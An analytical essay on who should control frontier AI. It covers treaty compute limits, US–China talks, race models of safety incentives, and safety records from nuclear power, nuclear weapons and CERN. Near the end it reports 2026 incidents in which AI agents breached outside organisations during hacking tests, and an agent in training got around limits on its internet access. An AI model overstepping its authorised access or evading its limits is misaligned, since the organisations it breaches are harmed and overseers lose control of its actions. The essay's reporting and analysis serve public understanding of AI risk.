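The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². Inspectors could therefore make the ban on large runs fairly hard to break, but small groups could easily ignore the rule on medium-sized ones. Such evasion would matter more if secret research made each operation more productive.

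### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about any of these arrangements. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. After their Washington summit in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would meet for the dialogue in November. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House statement did not give a starting date for the channel or define which incidents it would cover.

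On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel between them was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing that humans should control any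 decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two countries also want different things from international institutions. In 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai, that would set rules and encourage cooperation (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). It would not build AGI. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Back in Washington, he said the two countries could develop safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Three days before the summit, his administration had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed.

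An incident channel could still prevent a war over a misunderstanding, and it might lead to further agreements. Scher and colleagues would also start with small steps to build confidence, as earlier arms control did. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, but an intelligence explosion might not leave nine years between such steps.

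## What incentive does each kind of actor have to be careful?

Unless governments can enforce an agreement, whoever leads will decide for itself how careful to be. An actor that looks only after its own interests will take a precaution if

*p* × *h* × *D* > *C*

Here *D* is the total harm a catastrophe would do, *h* is the share of that harm the actor would bear, and *p* is how much the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe. *C* is the downside of the precaution for the actor, including the risk of losing the lead. For an actor that cared about everyone equally, *h* would be 1, because it would count all the harm as its own. For companies and governments, *h* is usually much lower, and a change of owner can alter both *h* and *C*.

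### Companies and the harm they cannot pay for

A company has good reasons to prevent ordinary accidents, since customers may leave, courts may award damages, and investors may sell their shares. These reasons weaken once the harm exceeds what the company owns, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. Anthropic was worth about \$1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If its AI did \$100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than a year's world economic output, its shareholders would bear at most 1.75 per cent of the loss through their shares.

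Suppose a precaution costs \$50 billion and lowers the probability of this catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth \$1 trillion to the world but only \$17.5 billion to the company's shareholders, so a company that served only its shareholders would reject it. Liability works reasonably well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but it works badly for the harm people fear most from a decisive lead, because that harm is too large for a company to pay for.

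Compulsory insurance would make developers somewhat more careful, since insurers would charge reckless ones more. But insurers can go bankrupt too. American law makes nuclear operators buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it caps their combined liability at roughly \$16 billion and leaves Congress to decide how to cover the rest.

Investors with shares in many companies have more to lose than the AI company itself, because a catastrophe would also destroy their other holdings. A pension fund should therefore want more caution than a founder whose wealth is all in one company. This favours Bostrom's widely owned companies, but only if pension funds have enough votes to influence the company's decisions, which they don't at Anthropic.

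AI companies partly share a reputation, since an accident at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the suggestion that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. It also includes a proposal that they jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum standards and let them police one another. Soon after Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. But the survey also includes a prediction that competition will push companies to release models even when they privately expect very large harms.

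*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies may rush to deploy AI when being first is valuable, or wait so that a rival discovers the dangers and suffers the harm. A company that expects AI to speed up AI research has little reason to wait, because by the time it has learned from the leader's mistakes, it may be too far behind to catch up.

Bankruptcy does not limit what executives could lose personally, because they would die too if AI killed everyone. Presidents and generals face the same risk, so the fear of death does not give one kind of owner more reason to be careful than another.

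### Governments and the trouble with policing yourself

A government should count more of the harm than a company would. If a catastrophe killed people evenly across the world, a US government that counted only American deaths would count 4.2 per cent of the total. Governments also have a duty to the public, don't report quarterly profits, and can pay for a delay out of taxes.

But any compensation for the damage comes from taxpayers, not from the officials who make the decisions. In 1947 fertiliser made in a US government programme exploded aboard a ship in Texas City, in a disaster that killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953, by four votes to three, that the victims could not make the government pay, because the law shields officials' policy judgements from such claims. Congress compensated them two years later. A government's decision to train a dangerous model could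 well count as a policy judgement too.

A public-private partnership might leave neither partner liable. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor can escape liability for a design flaw in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI company working to government specifications might claim the same protection.

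A state also struggles to regulate itself. If the AI project and its regulator both answer to the president, the regulator has to tell the president that his own project is unsafe. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An independent regulator would help, but secrecy could still keep legislators and the public from learning enough to object. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race encourages such secrecy.

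Finally, delay may be worse for a military project than for a company, because the company fears losing customers while the government may fear losing a war. So a government can value its citizens' lives highly and still take more risk than a company would.

### Coalitions and the slowest member

A coalition takes into account harm to more people than any one of its members would alone. In MacAskill's plan, the nine founding countries contain about 9 per cent of humanity. Each member also has a selfish reason to inspect the project.

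Inspection by many members can still be weak if each relies on the rest. Suppose each of nine members has a 20 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw, independently of the others. Together they have an 87 per cent chance of finding it. If each looks less carefully because eight others are looking, and its own chance falls to 5 per cent, their combined chance falls to 37 per cent. A coalition could avoid this by making a named member responsible for each check and having that member share its findings with the others.

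If every member of a coalition must approve a new model, the most reluctant member determines how fast the coalition moves. As in a worldwide body, this is safe unless a rival is close. If every member must approve a pause, the least careful member can block it. A coalition that wanted to be careful would therefore require wide agreement to go ahead but let a few members stop the project.

### The race to the precipice

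How much caution costs depends mostly on the competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *µ* is how much ability matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
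- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, since the prize has value only if the AI is safe. But the team also wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

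*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If there are two teams and *e* and *µ* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

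| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show how much a race can reduce the racers' own chances of a safe victory. In the two-team case with full enmity and full knowledge, each team has a one-in-six chance of winning safely. If both chose complete safety, each would have, on average, a one-in-two chance.

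More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

Some teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams are safest when none of them knows its own capability or anyone else's, but no government could keep developers from knowing this while they publish benchmark scores every month.

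### What a change of owner changes

The model never asks whether a team is a company or a government. Ownership matters only through the variables, and above all through enmity, which can be written as a ratio:

*e* = (what the actor loses if a rival succeeds) ÷ (what it loses if there is a disaster)

The ratio compares two losses, each measured against the actor succeeding itself. The numerator is how much the actor loses if a rival succeeds instead, and the denominator is how much it loses in a disaster, which depends on how much of the harm it bears.

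Suppose a company would be worth \$10 trillion if it won, \$1 trillion if it came second and nothing after a disaster. Compared with winning, it would lose \$9 trillion by coming second and \$10 trillion in a disaster, so its enmity, the ratio of the first loss to the second, is 0.9. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it came second has an enmity of 1, because a disaster would leave its shareholders no worse off than bankruptcy would. A company with other profitable businesses, such as Alphabet, has more to protect and should be more careful.

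If a government took over with the same commercial stakes, but also counted \$100 trillion of harm to its citizens from a disaster, its enmity would fall to 9/110, or about 0.08. If two such governments raced without knowing anyone's capability, and *µ* were 1, the risk would be zero, compared with 44 per cent for two such companies. But if each government thought that a hostile rival's victory would cost its country another \$90 trillion, its enmity would be 99/110, or 0.9, the same as the company's.

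| Arrangement | Who is left to race against | What losing would mean | Whose harm the owner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Companies at home and abroad | Lost profits, perhaps bankruptcy | Shareholders' |
| Widely owned companies | The same, unless one gets far ahead | Less, for investors who own shares in several | Investors', if they have votes |
| US government project | Mainly China | Possible military defeat | Americans' |
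| Coalition | Mainly China | The same, for more countries | Members' citizens' |
| Worldwide body | Nobody, if its ban holds | Little | Everyone's, in principle |

Nationalisation or a merger may thus reduce the number of rivals but make those that remain more hostile to each other. In the model, replacing five moderately hostile companies (the last row of the results) with two bitterly hostile states (the first row) lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent when nobody's capability is known, but makes no real difference when everyone's is known. Two moderately hostile states would be much safer than either of these.

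Sharing the winnings also lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to promises by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. If two companies each owned a third of the other, the winner would keep two-thirds of the prize and the loser would get one-third, so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. A state that mainly feared conquest might prefer a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. MacAskill's offer to countries in good standing has a similar structure.

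*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company wants the prize for arriving early and considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all three. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, the companies take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

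In Gan's main model, the contest for the prize causes most of the difference in risk. Removing it first eliminates over 90 per cent of the difference. Its average share across both orders of removing the two causes is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a version that starts from a lower risk. The proportions are more informative than the totals, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a published scenario. Gan also leaves out harm to anyone except the companies, which makes ignoring other people's losses look less important than it is.

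Gan's results still suggest that a rule binding every developer could achieve much of what people hope for from a new owner. A rule that only required more computing power for safety would achieve less. When Gan makes all three companies raise that share from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent, because they keep racing. One company's voluntary restraint also achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partly.

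### When safety research and information backfire

Better safety research can increase the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), attributes this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous. Suppose a state can deploy a modest AI system with a 10 per cent risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 50 per cent risk, and it chooses the modest one. A breakthrough then lowers the powerful system's risk to 20 per cent. The state may now switch to the powerful system, which would double the risk of disaster. If the breakthrough had lowered that system's risk to 5 per cent, switching would have made everyone safer.

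The same paper finds that a laggard is most dangerous when it fears the leader's victory and is close enough to win by cutting corners. Letting it catch up can then reduce the shared risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this, as people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A game is weak evidence about a government, but the finding is some evidence against the view that a larger American lead would make the whole race safer, because the rival might have more reason to take risks.

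Whether a government should therefore hide its progress depends on how predictable the race is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a variable they call decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65 per cent chance when it is 6. In their main example, making everyone's capabilities public is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and keeping them private is safer when it is higher.

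The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But openness can also make a rival hurry in a close race, as the Soviet Union's public success with Sputnik, the first satellite, did to the Americans.

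Transparency looks better when rivals can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up or slow down at any time, and each can resume racing if the other cheats. When companies hide their best models for longer before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Information may thus make an unrestrained race more dangerous but an agreement to slow down more stable, so inspectors are most useful when rivals already have such an agreement to enforce.

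Fudenberg and Koh also find that selfish companies can restrain themselves if the danger is high enough. In one example, the companies always race if a measure of the danger is below 0.5, and only restraint is stable above 1. Between those values, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. At 0.9, both would be better off holding back, but a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race too, because slowing down alone would earn it about 1.5 per cent less.

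*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that government subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably make a race safer, particularly when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A subsidy large enough to put one careful developer far ahead, as in Bostrom's single-company version, might work better.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the race has a finish line and a large prize for whoever crosses it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of conquest, and that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. If that is right, winning is worth less than the models assume, and actors have less to gain from cutting corners. This objection would be much weaker if an intelligence explosion did produce a decisive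 lead.

The models also treat each company or country as one person with one set of interests. But a company's chief executive, safety researchers and investors want different things, and so do a country's president, generals and regulators. A president will be blamed for ordering a six-month pause and losing the lead, but will get the credit for going ahead and being lucky. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to hold the president accountable. The benefits of caution may also arrive after the president has left office. A government can therefore have much more reason to be careful than the people running it do. How careful an actor is also depends heavily on details that no model includes, such as whether the safety staff can stop a training run without asking the person who promised to finish it.

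How dangerous an actor believes AI to be may matter even more. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how much risk it is taking. In their simplest case, two teams run a 50 per cent risk. If both teams believed the danger was only four-fifths of its true size, the same trade-off would lead them to choose a safety level of 0.25, and the real risk would rise to 75 per cent. If they believed it was two-thirds of its true size or less, they would take no precautions. An error of this size could easily outweigh the difference between a public and a private owner.

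An actor that believes AI is dangerous will not necessarily hold back either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which an actor that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to win the race. Investing in safety can create this incentive, because the developer that has done the most safety research has the best grounds for thinking it should win.

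## What does the safety record of companies, governments and consortia show?

Only private companies are publicly known to have run frontier AI projects. Comparing their safety record with that of governments and coalitions therefore requires analogies with power stations, nuclear weapons and particle colliders, some of which are much better than others.

### Public and private owners under the same law

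Public organisations seem to break rules somewhat more often than private ones doing the same job under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private American facilities under two environmental laws. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, with governments owning 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 large water utilities from 2010 to 2013, 89 per cent of them public. They adjusted for past violations, facility size and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment.

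| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | Slightly less likely | No |

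The differences between public and private facilities are smaller than they look. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised that rate by only about one percentage point. The clean-air difference was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large facility, though they think those facilities are too varied for a fair comparison. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference.

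The finding on testing and reporting is probably the most relevant to AI. A utility may break a health limit because the river it draws from is polluted, but whether it takes samples on time depends mostly on its managers. An AI project would have similar duties to test its models and report the results.

However, towns, counties and states owned nearly all the public facilities, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. Konisky and Teodoro think public agencies comply less partly because they struggle to raise money from voters. A president who believed national survival was at stake would hardly have that problem, but a national project would have more power to escape the rules. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, kept building a dam that threatened an endangered fish. It lost in the Supreme Court in 1978, and a year later Congress exempted the dam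 from the law.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), one of the study's authors said that privatisation was "not the only solution" and that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies could also work.

### Nuclear plants before and after their sale

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely, because an accident could do more harm than the owner could pay for. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete on the open electricity market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money.

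She compared the change at reactors that got new owners with the change at the others over the same period, so that nationwide trends would not distort the result. An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors. It reports the change both unadjusted and adjusted for how much the reactors ran, since the new owners ran them more.

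| Measure | Change after the sale | Change after adjusting for running time |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Chance could explain the unadjusted changes in shutdowns and enforcement actions, although an increase of more than about 6 per cent in either is unlikely. Chance is a less likely explanation for the adjusted results, except for fires. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalysed the shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect that was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, but the safest conclusion is that competition did not make the plants noticeably more dangerous.

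The study tests whether a stronger profit motive makes a private owner careless. It does not compare governments with companies, because the sellers were investor-owned utilities. Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it shuts down. Regulated utilities could pass part of that loss on to their customers, but the new owners could not.

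The explanation depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects every plant and can close an unsafe one. Hausman (2014) warns that her findings might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant about to close, whose owner has little reason to pay for repairs. AI companies have no such regulator, and a developer that expects to lose the race may also see little reason to pay for safety. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so she measured the risk of smaller events and assumed the two were correlated. A similar assumption would be riskier for AI, because a model that rarely makes ordinary mistakes might still have dangerous goals.

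Other evidence suggests that inspection matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that spent 10 per cent longer under review for an operating licence later had about 4 per cent fewer reportable safety events. This is only a correlation, though it remained after many adjustments.

### A state programme that hid its accidents

The American nuclear weapons programme is probably the best-documented case of a government managing an extremely dangerous technology in secret. None of its weapons has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That is a real achievement, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such an explosion is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is

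(1 − *p*)⁸⁰

This is still 5 per cent when *p* is 3.7 per cent, so the clean record cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the programme ran a risk that high each year and was lucky.

Near misses give more information. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to find them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal to take off instead, and pilots started moving fighters armed with nuclear missiles towards the runway. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

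Sagan also shows how a safety measure can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over Thule in Greenland to confirm whether the Soviet Union had attacked the early-warning radar there. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped flying bombers on airborne alert the next day.

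Sagan tested two theories of accidents. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failures if they put safety first, add backups and learn from mistakes. The other holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complex and move too fast for people to intervene. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted the second theory better, even though the weapons programme had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, which should have favoured the first.

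Secrecy made it harder to learn from nuclear weapons accidents. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained a government study that listed at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968 alone, most of them minor. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Schlosser's book, describes how weapons engineers had to overcome the Air Force's opposition to get better safety devices adopted.

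A government AI project would probably have the same secrecy and military pressure to keep its systems ready for use as nuclear weapons programs had. It would also investigate most of its own accidents. But we cannot conclude from this history that a company would have done better, because no company has ever commanded nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were also easier to make safe in one important way. Engineers could build a bomb that would not detonate without a particular electrical signal, whereas an AI might look for a way around such a safeguard.

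### A consortium that reviewed itself

Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a tiny black hole that would grow. CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own, to assess such dangers. They published their report in June 2008, and a committee of 20 outside scientists endorsed it.

Their main argument was that the Earth had already survived such collisions. High-energy particles from space constantly hit the Earth, and over its history they have caused as many collisions as about a million runs of the collider's whole programme. This argument did not fully cover black holes, because one made by a particle from space would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Two physicists therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough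 to stop even fast black holes, and pointed out that these stars survive for billions of years.

This is a good argument, but any argument can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to show why this matters. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total risk is

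0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. These numbers are invented, but the point applies strongly to AI, where arguments for safety are much less reliable than in particle physics.

The review also came late. CERN had approved the collider in 1994 and spent billions of Swiss francs on it by 2008, so its own physicists had good reason to want the machine to start. But CERN published its reasoning, so any physicist could check it for errors. A coalition AI project could likewise publish its testing methods, though not its models.

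Nine days after CERN's Large Hadron Collider started, a faulty connection between two magnets caused an explosive release of helium and damaged dozens of magnets. CERN published the cause, spent more than a year on repairs, and then ran the machine at about half its intended energy for three years until it could fix the remaining connections. People hope an international AI project would show this kind of patience.

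CERN could be patient because if Fermilab's rival collider had found the Higgs boson first, CERN would have lost a scientific discovery, with no military consequences. The accident also damaged only the machine and could not spread. The case is therefore evidence that several governments can run a technical project openly and slow down when something breaks, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so with a military rival a few months behind. AI researchers also have no natural evidence comparable to the particles from space, because superintelligence has never occurred in nature.

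### What AI companies promised and what they did

Until 2026, the best-known restraint on an AI company was Anthropic's voluntary 2023 pledge to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

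The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the report that the companies' voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

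A pledge that applies only to a clear leader might be reasonable, because a company that pauses alone while behind may achieve little. The pledge would also apply if one company had a decisive lead. But a company that once changed its policy under pressure could do so again, and it would decide for itself whether its lead was significant.

Two of the companies with the best reputations for safety have failed to contain their own AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these breaches happened in April.

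The companies were also slow to notice. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Outsiders then got a fairly full account. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published independent ones. These reports took about six weeks, whereas the public waited about 30 years for Sagan's account of the alarm in Wisconsin. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the companies, because they could not have hidden an attack that another company had already announced. An incident inside one company's data centres might stay secret for much longer.

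OpenAI also stopped some of its work, although no law required it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks.

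These decisions suggest that a company will sometimes slow down while a rival is close, contrary to the simplest view of racing. New models typically hold first place for about seven weeks, so even a two-week delay can reduce a company's time in the lead. But most of the pauses followed an incident, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A company can also keep using a model it has not released, so shelving a release protects the public from misuse but does much less about the danger that matters most for a decisive lead, an AI that does research inside the company.

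### How outsiders grade the companies

In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table's last column covers what the institute calls existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

| Company | Overall | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
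|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | Not graded | F | F |

Companies' safety records vary widely, so which company leads may matter as much as whether the leader is a company at all. The three failing companies come from three continents, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one country's rules or culture. Even the best companies have weak internal checks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

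The grades measure openness as well as safety. The experts relied on public documents and on a survey that only five companies answered, so a careful company that disclosed little would score badly. A secret government project would probably fail for the same reason, however safe it was. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so the grades partly depend on agreement with the index's publisher. Because the evidence ends in early June, the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

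### What governments did as overseers

Governments have also withdrawn earlier rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. The White House Accord of September 2026 again includes safeguards for companies, but they are voluntary.

Binding rules have had some effect where they exist. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some of the frameworks still lacked measurable limits and independent audits. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, but it caps fines at \$1 million per violation, less than a millionth of what Anthropic or OpenAI is worth.

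Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more countries now have government-backed institutes that test AI, but that work on responsible AI is falling behind deployment. The British and American institutes can find dangers that a developer has missed. But they mostly test models by agreement with the companies, and they cannot shut anything down as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

The US government acted quickly in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's best models. It later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model. This shows that officials can stop a release if they want to, but the companies had no published safety standard to meet.

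China has stricter rules, but its example shows that a state can control its AI companies tightly without making them careful about the largest risks. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, mainly to control the content they produce. Yet none of the three Chinese companies in the index scored above D−, and the institute describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

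The closest example of a government running frontier AI is the American military's use of it. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, the military used AI to help choose targets, and reports linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that had reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic understood the model but could not see what the military did with it, and the officials who could see had reason to keep it secret. If a government ran its own frontier project, one organisation would at least have both kinds of knowledge, but outsiders might learn even less.
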